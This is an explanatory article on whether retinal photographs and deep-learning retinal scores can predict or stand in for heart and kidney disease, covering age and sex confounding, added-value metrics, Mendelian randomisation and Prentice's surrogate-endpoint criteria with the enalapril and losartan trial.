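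### Measuring added value

Researchers fit two models to the same people. The first predicts the outcome from age, sex and the other risk factors that doctors already use, and the second adds the retinal score. The score's added value is the increase in AUC from the first model to the second. The score's own AUC doesn't measure this, because a program that detects only age can predict heart attacks and still add nothing to a model that includes age. When researchers follow people over time, they usually replace the AUC with the C-index (or C-statistic), the share of comparable pairs in which the person with the higher predicted risk has the event first.

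Many studies also report a continuous net reclassification index, which is based on whether each person's predicted risk rises or falls when researchers add the retinal score. For people who later have an event, researchers subtract the share whose risk fell from the share whose risk rose. For everyone else they do the reverse, and they add the two results. If risk rises for 55 per cent of the people with events and falls for 55 per cent of the others, the index is 0.2. A rise from 8.0 to 8.1 per cent counts as much as a rise from 8 to 18, so a retinal score with a seemingly large index may change very few decisions.

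A simpler check is to test the prediction among people of the same sex and similar age. If it works in the whole sample but fails in every such group, its accuracy came from age and sex.

### Risk factors and heart attacks

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained programs at Google on photographs from 284,335 people. Among 12,026 UK Biobank volunteers new to the programs, the age estimates were wrong by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the average age. The AUC for sex was 0.97. Estimates of systolic blood pressure were wrong by about 11 mmHg on average, compared with 15 for guessing the average. These estimates rose with the true pressure only up to about 150 mmHg and then levelled off, so the photographs were least informative about people with the most dangerous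 pressures.

The researchers then trained a program to predict major cardiac events within five years from the retinal photograph. Its AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of SCORE, a European risk calculator. But age alone and systolic pressure alone each had an AUC of 0.66. The program's confidence interval was wide, from 0.65 to 0.74, because only 150 people in the test group had an event. Since men have more heart attacks than women of the same age, a program that could detect only age and sex might have done about as well.

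A photograph can predict about as well as SCORE without adding anything to it. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Markers and Diseases Using Retinal Fundus Images* (Li, Isaksen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Google team also tested the two together and found no evidence of improvement. With so few events, the team could have missed a small improvement.

### Predictions within one sex or age group

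*Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (Gerrits, Elen and colleagues, 2020) compared each retinal prediction with a simple regression on age and sex, using data from 3,000 Qatar Biobank participants. It scored predictions by R², the share of the variation between people that a prediction accounts for. An R² of 0 means a prediction is no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means it is worse. Predictions from the photographs did better than the regression for blood pressure, HbA1c, body mass index and total cholesterol. The regression did better for all the other measurements, including testosterone and relative fat mass.

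The researchers then trained separate programs on women and on men. Because this roughly halved the number of photographs, they also trained one on a random half of the full set for a fairer comparison. The last column of the table shows how well the original program did among participants over 50.

| R² for | Everyone | Random half | Women only | Men only | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
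| Diastolic pressure | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| HbA1c | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Relative fat mass | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Testosterone | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The program's testosterone estimates were almost useless within either sex. They seemed good when men and women were tested together because the program had detected each person's sex, and men have much more testosterone. Dividing people by age did not reveal this, because every age group contained both sexes. A test within groups can therefore reveal a shared cause only if the people in each group are alike in that cause.

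Sex cannot explain the results for systolic pressure, since the program for women did better than the one trained on a random half of everyone. Age probably explains part of them, since R² was 0.40 in the whole sample but between 0.23 and 0.30 in the three younger age groups. Some of that drop is expected, because people of similar age vary less in blood pressure. The R² of 0.04 among people over 50 is more worrying because most heart attacks occur in this group, although it comes from only about 150 people.

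Gerrits and colleagues conclude that the retina contains unique information about blood pressure, HbA1c and fat mass. The evidence is reasonable for blood pressure and HbA1c but weak for fat mass, which age and sex predicted better than the photograph did. Even the extra information about blood pressure is not yet evidence about the heart, because blood pressure affects both the retina and the heart, and a cuff measures it more accurately.

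### Adding a retinal score to a risk calculator

Some researchers have trained programs on a measurement of the heart itself, the calcium that a CT scan can show in the walls of the coronary arteries, which is a sign of arterial disease. *Deep-learning-based cardiovascular risk stratification using coronary artery calcium scores* (2021) describes RetiCAC, a program that estimates from retinal images whether this calcium is present. Its AUC was 0.74, higher than that of any single clinical measurement. Combining those measurements would have made a stricter comparison, because calcium builds up with age and any program that detects age will partly predict it.

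The researchers also added RetiCAC to the Pooled Cohort Equation, an American risk calculator, for 47,679 UK Biobank participants. The reclassification index was 0.26 (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.36). This is evidence that RetiCAC adds predictive value, but only 337 participants had a fatal cardiovascular event, and the index does not measure how much anyone's estimated risk changed.

Tseng, Rim and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a deep-learning-based retinal biomarker (Reti-CVD)*, tested an improved version against QRISK3, the calculator British doctors use to decide who should be offered statins. They followed 48,260 UK Biobank participants for a median of 11 years. The group with high retinal scores had 13.1 cardiovascular events per 1,000 person-years, compared with 2.6 in the group with low scores. However, the high-score group was also older (64 on average, compared with 51)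 and had a larger share of men (69 per cent, compared with 34).

After adjustment for QRISK3, each step from low to moderate to high was associated with a 41 per cent higher rate of events. The adjustment was coarse because it used only five QRISK3 categories, so a risk of 0.5 per cent counted the same as one of 4.9 per cent. The C-statistics are more informative because they use the full QRISK3 score.

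| C-statistic | Not taking statins | Mild untreated hypertension | Aged 40 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reti-CVD alone | 0.624 | 0.591 | 0.611 |
| Reti-CVD, age and sex | 0.699 | 0.663 | 0.681 |
| QRISK3 | 0.682 | 0.639 | 0.650 |
| QRISK3 and Reti-CVD | 0.696 | 0.652 | 0.674 |

Adding Reti-CVD to QRISK3 improved the prediction of events in all three groups by a small but statistically significant amount, between 0.013 and 0.023. In the first group, about 14 more of every 1,000 pairs were in the right order.

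It is less clear that the gain came from the blood vessels, because the table has no row for age and sex without the photograph. Reti-CVD with age and sex did better than QRISK3, even though QRISK3 includes age, sex, smoking and many illnesses. Either the photograph adds a lot to age and sex, or age and sex alone predict about as well as QRISK3 in these volunteers. If age and sex alone predict that well, QRISK3 gives age the wrong weight for this population, and a retinal score that reflects age could improve the prediction just by correcting that weight. Three of the paper's authors had financial ties to Mediwhale, the company behind the program, so a test by an independent group would be valuable.

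Reti-CVD could matter most for people near the treatment threshold. British guidelines recommend statins at a ten-year risk of 10 per cent. Among people not taking statins whose QRISK3 score was between 7.5 and 10, those with a high retinal score had 11.5 events per 1,000 person-years, compared with 7.9 for those with a moderate score and 7.2 for those with a low one. That rate would put the high-score group above the threshold, but its confidence interval (8.9 to 15.0) extends below it.

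Only four of the 24 studies that Li, Isaksen and colleagues reviewed compared retinal predictions of future events with a standard risk score, and three of these reported an improvement. None was a randomised trial of whether using the photograph benefits patients.

### Training on a score that contains age

Training a program to predict heart attacks takes many examples, and heart attacks are rare in healthy volunteers. Some researchers have therefore trained programs to reproduce a risk calculator's score, which they can compute for everyone. But age usually contributes the most to such a score, so the training target already includes a factor that affects both the retina and the heart.

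Suppose age accounts for 70 per cent of the variation in a risk score, and smoking, blood pressure and other factors unrelated to age account for the rest. A program detects only age, and its age estimates have an R² of 0.8, about as good as the best current ones. It will account for 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of the variation in the risk score, a correlation of 0.75. It will also predict heart attacks, because older people have more of them, but among people of the same age its correlation with the risk score will be zero.

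The 2025 Australian trial *Real-world feasibility, accuracy and acceptability of automated retinal photography* tested a program of this kind in two general practices. Its developers had trained it on 41,530 UK Biobank participants to reproduce the World Health Organization (WHO) risk score, which combines age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol. The correlation between the two scores was 0.53 among 339 patients, but 0.44 among women, 0.26 among men and 0.34 among people aged 60 or over. The narrower range of risk within each group explains part of the drop, but among men the program's score accounts for only 7 per cent of the variation in the WHO score.

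The program and the WHO score placed 63 per cent of patients in the same risk category (low, moderate or high). Since most patients were at low risk, random assignment with the same category totals would have produced 54 per cent agreement. Of the 33 patients with a high WHO score, the program rated eight as high and 11 as low.

The researchers used UK Biobank to test how well the program predicted events, because the trial did not follow patients to see who became ill. The program's AUC was 0.672, against 0.693 for the WHO score. They call this comparable accuracy, but they did not report an AUC for age and sex alone. Comparable accuracy also doesn't show that the program adds information to the WHO score, since a program that only reproduced the score would be equally accurate.

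Age can also affect the results through the standard a program is tested against. Yi (2023), in *Cardiovascular disease risk assessment using a deep learning based retinal biomarker*, tested whether Reti-CVD identified people whom three standard calculators placed at intermediate or high risk. All three calculators include age, so agreement with them is weak evidence about the heart, even though Reti-CVD was trained using calcium scans.

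Leaving age out of what a program is trained to predict reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Zhao, Yong and colleagues (2026), in *Retinal photographs to predict life's essential 8 for cardiovascular risk stratification*, trained a program to predict Life's Essential 8, an American health score based on diet, exercise, smoking, sleep, weight, cholesterol, glucose and blood pressure. Blood pressure and glucose rise with age, so a program can improve its guesses about them by detecting age. The program's predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the true scores. People in the second-best quarter of retinal scores died at half the rate of those in the worst quarter, but after adjustment for age, sex, income and similar factors, their death rate was 86 per cent of the worst quarter's.

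Some of the association remained after further adjustment for the health score itself. Each standard deviation improvement in retinal score was associated with a 10 per cent lower rate of cardiovascular events (interval 4 to 14). However, the health score averages eight items, so two people with the same score can have very different blood pressures. Blood pressure could therefore still explain the remaining association.

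### Retinal age

Another approach is to train a program to estimate age and then study its errors. The retinal age gap is the estimated age minus the true age, and a positive gap supposedly means that a person is ageing faster than average. The raw gap is misleading because these programs overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. If the estimates follow the line 0.8 × age + 11.5, a typical 40-year-old gets 43.5 and a typical 70-year-old gets 67.5. The younger person seems to be ageing fast and the older one slowly, although both are average.

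Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, corrected for this by subtracting the constant and dividing by the slope, which gives 40 and 70 in the example. The corrected gap has no linear correlation with age, so age is much less likely to explain what the gap predicts. In 71,343 UK Biobank participants, a larger gap was associated with higher risks of death, stroke, dementia, cancer and cardiovascular disease. The increases were 3 to 20 per cent per standard deviation, after adjustment for age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and diabetes.

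Adding the gap significantly improved the C-index for death, stroke and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), but not for cardiovascular disease overall. Trofimova and colleagues point out that strong predictors such as age leave little room for the C-index to rise, so a useful predictor can fail to improve it significantly. The gap may have improved the prediction of COPD simply because it reflected how much people had smoked. Smoking was the strongest predictor of COPD, and the gap was larger in people who had smoked more, but the researchers adjusted only for whether people smoked, not for how much.

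Whether the gap reflects blood vessels is also doubtful. It correlated only weakly with vessel density and width. One of its strongest genetic associations was with *OCA2*, a gene for eye pigmentation, which suggests that the colour of the photograph affects the estimate. In the Rotterdam Study, a Dutch population study, the program underestimated age by almost two years on average, perhaps because the camera was different or the participants were healthier.

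In *Disentangling and Fusing Neurostructural and Vascular Ageing for Retinal Age Prediction*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted age separately from nerve tissue, imaged with OCT, and from vessels, imaged with OCT angiography. The average error was 4.07 years from nerve tissue and 7.37 from vessels. Combining the two reduced it only to 4.02, so at present retinal age seems to measure mostly nerve tissue. However, the test group had just 76 people, and movement spoils angiography more easily, so the vessels may contain more information about age than this study found.

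### When nobody has measured the risk factors

Even if a retinal photograph only summarises known risk factors, it could be useful where those factors have not been recorded. Poplin and colleagues cite an American heart registry in which fewer than 30 per cent of patients had all the data needed for a ten-year risk score. In the Australian trial, only about a quarter of patients had ever had a cardiovascular risk assessment, and the automated camera took a median of under two minutes to produce a result. People with diabetes already have regular eye photographs. *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images* found that a retinal score from such photographs performed about as well as a clinical risk score and predicted events independently of it. *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)*, a 2026 review, argues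 similarly that even a small gain has practical value if it requires no invasive test.

This is a good argument for using the photograph as a cheap screening test, but it has limits. Clinics almost always know a patient's age and sex, so the photograph has to predict better than those two facts alone, even where everything else is missing. In the American registry, cholesterol was the item most often missing, and the photograph is particularly poor at estimating it. In the Qatari study, R² was at most 0.05 for every type of blood fat, although many participants were taking drugs that lower cholesterol. A photograph may therefore replace a missing blood pressure reading better than it replaces a blood test.

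### Does retinopathy cause kidney disease?

Adjustment fails when researchers have measured a shared cause badly or not at all, so some use Mendelian randomisation instead. If retinopathy itself harmed the kidney, gene variants that raise the risk of retinopathy should also raise the risk of nephropathy. Researchers divide each variant's effect on nephropathy by its effect on retinopathy, both measured in log odds. A variant that raises the log odds of retinopathy by 0.10 and those of nephropathy by 0.028 has a ratio of 0.28, which corresponds to an odds ratio of e^0.28, or 1.32. The researchers then average the ratios, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

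This average estimates the causal effect of retinopathy on nephropathy only if the variants affect the risk of retinopathy, are unrelated to confounders such as ancestry, and affect nephropathy only through retinopathy. Researchers can check the first assumption directly but can test the other two only in part.

Fang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Correlation between diabetic retinopathy and diabetic nephropathy*, applied the method to European genetic data. They found an odds ratio of 1.32 (interval 1.21 to 1.43), and 1.67 for proliferative retinopathy, and concluded that retinopathy is causally associated with nephropathy.

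The third assumption is very doubtful here, because nobody can have diabetic retinopathy or diabetic nephropathy without diabetes. Fang and colleagues compared 3,283 people with diabetic nephropathy with 210,463 others from a Finnish biobank, most of whom presumably did not have diabetes. In such a comparison, any variant that causes diabetes will seem to cause both complications.

Suppose 10 per cent of people without a certain genetic variant have diabetes, compared with 12 per cent of carriers. In both groups, 20 per cent of those with diabetes develop retinopathy and 10 per cent develop nephropathy, and neither complication affects the other. Retinopathy then occurs in 2.0 per cent of non-carriers and 2.4 per cent of carriers, and nephropathy in 1.0 and 1.2 per cent. From these figures, Mendelian randomisation would estimate a causal odds ratio of about 2.7, although there is no causal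 effect. A few overlooked diabetes variants among many irrelevant ones could therefore produce an odds ratio of 1.32.

The researchers tried to exclude such variants by removing five of their 20 that a database linked to diabetes, HbA1c or insulin resistance, but a database includes only links already found. They had also relaxed the usual threshold for choosing variants from p < 5 × 10⁻⁸ to p < 10⁻⁵, which makes it less certain that each one affects retinopathy. Adjusting for genetic influences on HbA1c did not weaken the result, but the data on those influences came from people without diabetes and may miss the genes that cause the disease. Tests for disagreement between the variants found none, but they could easily have missed it with so few variants.

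Other results in the same paper fit a shared cause better. The odds ratio was 1.96 for kidney complications of type 1 diabetes and 1.26 for those of type 2, as one would expect if some of the remaining variants raise the risk of type 1 diabetes. The study found no effect on the kidney's filtration rate, which, according to the paper, was measured in people with diabetes. In a group where everyone has diabetes, a variant can't affect filtration by causing the disease. The mechanisms the paper proposes, such as proteins damaged by excess glucose, also fit a shared cause, because they injure the eye and the kidney separately.

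Reversing the analysis would have helped test whether diabetes variants produced the result, because if they did, nephropathy would also seem to cause retinopathy. The study also leaves open Fitzgerald and colleagues' suggestion that inherited differences explain why one patient's eyes fail and another's kidneys do. To test that, researchers would need to find variants that affect only one of the two organs in people with diabetes.

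## When treatment changes the readout but not the organ

Gene variants are only a substitute for an experiment. In a randomised trial, researchers can give some patients a drug and others a placebo, then check whether the eye and the hidden organ respond together. The claim that the eye can serve as a surrogate for the organ depends on this kind of evidence.

One practical reason to want the retina as a surrogate for the kidney is that the retina can change measurably within five years, while diabetes usually takes 20 to 25 years to destroy the kidneys. *Do inhibitors of the renin–angiotensin system prevent chronic kidney disease?* estimates that a trial in patients at an early stage would have to run for 10 to 20 years to show that a drug prevents kidney failure.

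### Prentice's definition and four criteria

Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the readout and T the outcome that matters. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that S is a surrogate for T only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. In symbols:

f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)

Here f(S | Z) is the distribution of the readout among patients on treatment Z. If a treatment leaves the readout unchanged, it must leave the outcome unchanged too, and vice versa. The definition always refers to particular treatments. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not of cholesterol drugs.

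Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out four criteria based on Prentice's paper:

1. The treatment affects the outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
2. The treatment affects the readout: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
3. The readout predicts the outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
4. Once the readout is known, the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

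One example is a trial of interferon for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The readout was whether patients had lost at least two lines on a reading chart at six months, and the outcome was whether they had lost at least three lines at one year.

| | Placebo | Interferon |
|---|---|---|
| Readout: two lines lost at six months | 38/103 (36.9%) | 47/87 (54.0%) |
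| Outcome: three lines lost at one year | 39/103 (37.9%) | 47/87 (54.0%) |
| Outcome among patients with the early loss | 30/38 (78.9%) | 38/47 (80.9%) |
| Outcome among patients without it | 9/65 (13.8%) | 9/40 (22.5%) |

Interferon worsened patients' sight at both times, and early loss strongly predicted later loss, so the first three criteria are met. The fourth requires the two percentages in each of the last two rows to differ only by chance.

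This requirement is demanding because it rules out any effect of treatment on the outcome that bypasses the readout. Prentice notes that for tumour shrinkage to be a surrogate for survival, the treatments must not differ in fatal side effects. For retinopathy to be a surrogate for kidney failure, a patient without retinopathy would need to have the same risk of kidney failure whether or not a drug had prevented the retinopathy.

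A significance test can't establish the fourth criterion either, because a non-significant difference may only mean the trial was small. Among the interferon patients without early loss, the odds of later loss were 1.8 times as high on the drug as on placebo (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.65 to 5.0). The data are compatible with the criterion, but also with a large effect that the readout missed.

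A readout can also work perfectly well without meeting the criterion. In the earlier shared-cause model, a drug that only lowers the exposure U by one unit lowers both the retinal score S and the kidney score by 1, so the change in the retinal score equals the drug's effect on the kidney score. But the best guess of a patient's kidney score is halfway between their retinal score and the average for their treatment group, which gives S/2 without the drug and (S − 1)/2 with it. Two patients with the same retinal score therefore have different expected kidney scores if only one of them took the drug. This happens because the retinal score is a noisy measurement of U, so knowing whether a patient took the drug improves the estimate of U.

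Conversely, a readout with more than two values can meet the second, third and fourth criteria and still give the wrong answer. Buyse and Molenberghs construct an example with three grades of readout, in which the risk of the outcome is 20, 50 and 80 per cent whatever the treatment. On one treatment, 10, 60 and 30 per cent of patients have these grades, and on the other, 30, 20 and 50 per cent do. The treatments affect the readout differently, but 56 per cent of patients have the outcome on both. Retinopathy scales have many steps, so a drug could shift patients along the scale in this way without changing the average risk to the kidney.

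### How much of the effect a readout captures

A readout that captures most of a treatment's effect might still be useful. In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed measuring the proportion of the effect explained:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect among patients with the same readout / total effect)

In the interferon trial, treatment raised the risk of losing three lines by 16.2 percentage points. Among patients with the same readout, it raised the risk by about 5.6 points on average, so the readout accounts for about 66 per cent of the effect. If the effects are measured in log odds, that share is about 45 per cent for the same patients.

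The proportion explained is not a true proportion, because it can fall below 0 or above 100 per cent. If a drug prevents two units of kidney damage through the readout and causes one unit by another route, its total benefit is 1 and its benefit at a fixed readout is −1, so the proportion explained is 200 per cent. In the shared-cause model it is 50 per cent, although the retina shows the drug's effect exactly. Freedman and colleagues wanted the lower end of the proportion's confidence interval to exceed a value such as 50 or 75 per cent. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that this is possible only if the treatment has an overwhelming effect on the outcome, which is rare.

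They propose two other quantities: the association between readout and outcome among patients on the same treatment, and the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the readout. In the interferon trial, the relative effect was 0.66/0.70 in log odds, or 0.94, so the harm at six months was a good guide to the harm at one year. But to predict a new drug's effect this way, researchers have to assume that its relative effect would be the same, which they can't check from a single trial.

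With many trials, researchers can plot each treatment's effect on the outcome against its effect on the readout and see how closely the points follow a line. The table shows two imaginary sets of results from four trials.

| Reduction in | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy progression | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Kidney failure, first set | 4% | 11% | 14% | 21% |
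| Kidney failure, second set | 21% | 4% | 14% | 11% |

In both sets, every drug helps both organs, and the average reduction in kidney failure is 12.5 per cent. In the first set, the effect on the retina accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the effect on the kidney. In the second, it accounts for 13 per cent, and drugs that help the retina more tend to help the kidney less. Only the first set would justify using the retina to predict a fifth drug's effect on the kidney, and only if that drug worked like the other four.

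### Three routes to the surrogate paradox

With a poor surrogate, a treatment can improve the readout and still make the outcome worse, even though the readout correlates with good outcomes. This is called the surrogate paradox, and VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates*, identified three ways it can happen.

The treatment may worsen the outcome through a mechanism that does not involve the readout. Buyse and Molenberghs cite the heart drugs encainide and flecainide, which suppressed irregular heartbeats but more than tripled overall mortality.

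The correlation between readout and outcome may also come from a shared cause that hides the readout's real effect. Suppose high blood pressure S is a sign of long-standing damage U, but at this late stage it also helps push blood through the damaged kidney. The kidney score might then be H = U − 0.3S + e2. Patients with higher pressure still have worse kidneys on average, because U affects the score more strongly, but a drug that lowers pressure by one unit makes the score 0.3 worse.

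In the third route, the treatment may improve the readout in one group of people while the readout affects the outcome in another. This requires neither a harmful side effect nor a shared cause. For example, 1,000 people with diabetes might fall into two groups. In the 700 in group A, the risk of kidney failure is 10 per cent whatever their blood pressure. In the 300 in group B, it is 50 per cent with high blood pressure and 10 per cent without. A drug affects the kidney only through blood pressure, which it lowers in most of group A but raises in some of group B.

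| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, group A | 350 | 140 |
| High blood pressure, group B | 150 | 210 |
| High blood pressure, everyone | 500 | 350 |
| Kidney failure, group A | 70 | 70 |
| Kidney failure, group B | 90 | 114 |
| Kidney failure, everyone | 160 | 184 |

Without the drug, 22 per cent of people with high blood pressure develop kidney failure, compared with 10 per cent of people without it, so blood pressure looks like a good surrogate for kidney failure. The drug reduces the number of people with high blood pressure by 30 per cent but causes 24 extra cases of kidney failure. A trial that recorded kidney failure would reveal this harm, but researchers use a surrogate so that they don't have to wait for that outcome.

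### The enalapril and losartan trial

One trial compared the retina with kidney tissue under treatment. In *Renal and retinal effects of enalapril and losartan in type 1 diabetes*, Mauer, Zinman and colleagues (2009) tested two drugs that act on the renin–angiotensin system, a set of hormones that raises blood pressure. Enalapril reduces production of the hormone angiotensin II, and losartan blocks its receptor. The 285 patients in Minneapolis, Toronto and Montreal had had type 1 diabetes for 2 to 20 years, and had normal blood pressure, normal kidney function and no excess albumin in the urine. They received one of the drugs or a placebo for five years, and had a kidney biopsy before and after. Of the 1,065 people screened, 707 declined to take part.

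The main outcome was the share of each glomerulus that the mesangium occupies. This share grows as diabetic nephropathy develops and averaged 0.21 at the start. For the retina, the researchers counted patients whose retinopathy worsened by at least two steps on a 15-step scale. The table includes progression rates from *Early RAS-blockade in type 1 diabetes slows retinal damage* (2009), a summary of the trial.

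| Over five years | Placebo | Enalapril | Losartan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy worse by two steps or more | 38% | 25% | 21% |
| Increase in the mesangium's share | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| New microalbuminuria | 6% | 4% | 17% |

In *Benefits of Renin-Angiotensin Blockade on Retinopathy in Type 1 Diabetes* (Harindhanavudhi, Mauer and colleagues, 2011), the adjusted odds of retinopathy progression were 65 per cent lower with enalapril than with placebo (confidence interval 15 to 86) and 70 per cent lower with losartan (27 to 88). The reductions in risk were smaller, though still a substantial benefit to the eye. The paper's counts add up to 28 of 74 patients progressing on placebo and 34 of 148 on either drug, so the risk fell from 38 to 23 per cent and the unadjusted odds fell by about half.

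In the kidneys, neither drug differed significantly from placebo in its effect on the mesangium or any other structural measurement, and filtration declined at a similar rate in all three groups. Microalbuminuria, a slight excess of albumin in the urine that is often the first clinical sign of diabetic kidney disease, was nearly three times as common with losartan as with placebo.

Losartan's effects look like a surrogate paradox, since it protected small vessels as judged by the retina but made the kidneys worse as judged by the urine. The evidence for harm is thin, because in groups of about 95 the percentages correspond to roughly 16 patients and 6. *Renin-Angiotensin-Aldosterone System Blockade in Diabetic Nephropathy* describes much larger trials of candesartan, a drug of the same type, in 3,326 people with type 1 diabetes and 1,905 with type 2. After 4.7 years, microalbuminuria was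 no more common on candesartan than on placebo. The losartan result may therefore be due to chance or to something specific to losartan.

Microalbuminuria is also only a readout, and a drug can change it without changing the patient's outcome. Diabetes on the Net describes three trials of more intensive treatment with drugs that act on this hormone system. In all three, the treatment reduced albumin in the urine but brought no clinical benefit and caused more adverse events. The mesangium is also a stand-in for kidney failure. *ACE-I and ARBs in early diabetic nephropathy* (2002), which sets out the design of the enalapril and losartan trial, explains that a study of kidney failure starting this early would have been impractically long and large. The trial therefore tested whether the retina could stand in for kidney tissue, a weaker claim than that it could stand in for kidney failure.

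### Correlated before treatment

*The relationship of diabetic retinopathy to preclinical diabetic glomerulopathy lesions* (Klein, Zinman and colleagues, 2005) compared the same patients' first kidney biopsies with their first retinal photographs, both taken before treatment began. All the structural measurements of the kidney were worse in patients with more severe retinopathy, even after adjustment for other risk factors. Retinopathy was not related to blood pressure, albumin in the urine, creatinine or filtration rate. The photographs therefore showed something about early kidney damage that the standard kidney tests did not.

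Retinopathy passed a demanding diagnostic test but did not show how two drugs affected the kidney in the same group of patients. The shared-cause model allows both results if the drugs acted directly on the retina. In *Aggiornamento dalla letteratura*, a commentary on the trial, Giorgino and Leonardini (2009) suggest a mechanism. The eye produces its own angiotensin II where retinopathy develops, so blocking the hormone may protect the retina whatever happens elsewhere in the body. Lower blood pressure could also have contributed. The benefit remained after adjustment for blood pressure, but Giorgino and Leonardini think this does not rule out a pressure effect.

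Klein, Myers and colleagues (2010), in *Relationship of blood pressure to retinal vessel diameter in type 1 diabetes*, measured the width of arterioles and venules in 147 of the patients at the start and 124 after five years. At the start, arterioles averaged roughly 159 micrometres wide and were about 3 micrometres narrower for each additional 10 mmHg of average systolic pressure over 24 hours. But unlike retinopathy, the width of arterioles and venules did not change significantly with either drug. A researcher using retinopathy as the surrogate would have concluded that the drugs protected small vessels, while one using vessel width would have concluded that they did nothing. The second conclusion matches the biopsies, but this is poor evidence for vessel width as a surrogate, because a measurement that never responds to treatment would also give the right result whenever a drug failed.

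A better test of a readout for monitoring is whether its changes track changes in the organ. Klein, Knudtson and colleagues (2010), in *The relationship of retinal vessel diameter to changes in diabetic nephropathy*, had photographs and biopsies from the start and end of the trial for 234 patients. Patients whose arterioles narrowed tended to accumulate more mesangial material, but the correlation was only −0.14. Widening of the venules correlated at 0.20 with expansion of the tissue between the kidney's tubules. These correlations account for 2 and 4 per cent of the variation, and changes in width were not significantly related to most of the other kidney measurements. Wider arterioles at the start also predicted more kidney damage later, whereas narrowing over the five years was associated with damage, so a doctor could not easily turn these results into a rule for monitoring patients.

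Retinopathy may be no better for monitoring more advanced disease. *Retinal Vascular Signs as Screening and Prognostic Factors for Chronic Kidney Disease* summarises a 2019 study by Grunwald of 1,583 patients over about three and a half years, in which kidney function declined at the same rate whether or not retinopathy worsened. The study was observational, so one unusual drug can't explain the mismatch.

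### Could the kidneys have benefited unseen?

One defense of the retina is that the drugs did help the kidney but the trial was too small to detect it. This explains the enalapril result better than the losartan one. For enalapril it is quite plausible. The mesangium's share rose by 0.011 less than on placebo, with a p-value of 0.38, which implies a confidence interval from roughly 0.036 less to 0.014 more. The increase on placebo was 0.016, so the result is compatible with enalapril stopping the growth completely. For losartan the interval runs from about 0.007 less to 0.027 more, so a small benefit is possible but a complete halt is unlikely.

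The patients were also at a very early stage of kidney disease. *Plasma bradykinin and early diabetic nephropathy lesions in type 1 diabetes mellitus*, which analyses the same cohort, reports that the filtration rate fell by an average of only 7.2 units over five years, from nearly 130. Just two patients ended below 60, a common threshold for chronic kidney disease. The researchers required normal urine in people who had had diabetes for up to 20 years. They acknowledged that this may have selected patients whose kidneys resist diabetic damage. Such selection would have left the drug little damage to prevent.

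Drugs of this kind do help once the kidney is leaking albumin. *Blood pressure reduction and RAAS inhibition in diabetic kidney disease* describes a two-year trial of captopril, which works like enalapril, in 235 people with type 1 diabetes and microalbuminuria. Heavy protein loss developed in 7.6 per cent of those on captopril and 23.1 per cent of those on placebo. The review of trial lengths cited earlier reports a meta-analysis in which these drugs reduced serious kidney outcomes in diabetic nephropathy by 36 per cent. The evidence from tissue is weaker. *The role of renin angiotensin system inhibition in kidney repair* reports that small studies of patients with microalbuminuria found a thinner glomerular membrane after three to four years of treatment, but a larger study of 59 patients did not confirm this. Together, these results suggest that retina and kidney might well have improved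 together in sicker patients. If so, a surrogate that works at one stage of a disease may fail at another, and researchers would have to validate it at each stage.

The retina's response also varied between patients. Harindhanavudhi and colleagues found that among people who began the trial with an HbA1c above 7.5 per cent, retinopathy progressed in 46 per cent on placebo and 27 per cent on either drug. Below that level, it progressed in 11 per cent of both groups. However, only six people with the lower HbA1c progressed, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.06 to 22.5, so the drugs may have worked just as well in these patients.

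The two organs may need different lengths of time to respond to treatment. Fioretto, Steffes and colleagues (1998), in *Reversal of Lesions of Diabetic Nephropathy after Pancreas Transplantation*, followed eight people with type 1 diabetes whose transplants had restored normal blood glucose. Their kidney lesions had not improved after five years, but had clearly improved after ten. If kidney tissue takes that long to respond even to a cure for high glucose, a five-year biopsy could miss a real benefit. This argument is weaker for the enalapril and losartan trial, which tested whether the drugs slowed new damage, because that should take less time to detect than the repair of old damage. Without a biopsy at ten years, nobody can tell whether the drugs had a delayed benefit or none.

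Under Prentice's definition, a surrogate that fails for one treatment may still be valid for another. Better glucose control acts on the shared cause, so if the shared-cause model is right, the eye and kidney should improve together. They did in the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, where intensive insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes reduced both retinopathy and albumin in the urine. The retina could therefore be a reasonable surrogate for the kidney in trials of glucose control, even if it is a bad one in trials of drugs that also act inside the eye. But this restriction makes the surrogate much less useful, because researchers want surrogates mainly for new drugs, and they seldom know beforehand which organs a new drug acts on directly.

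### Similar drugs in established kidney disease

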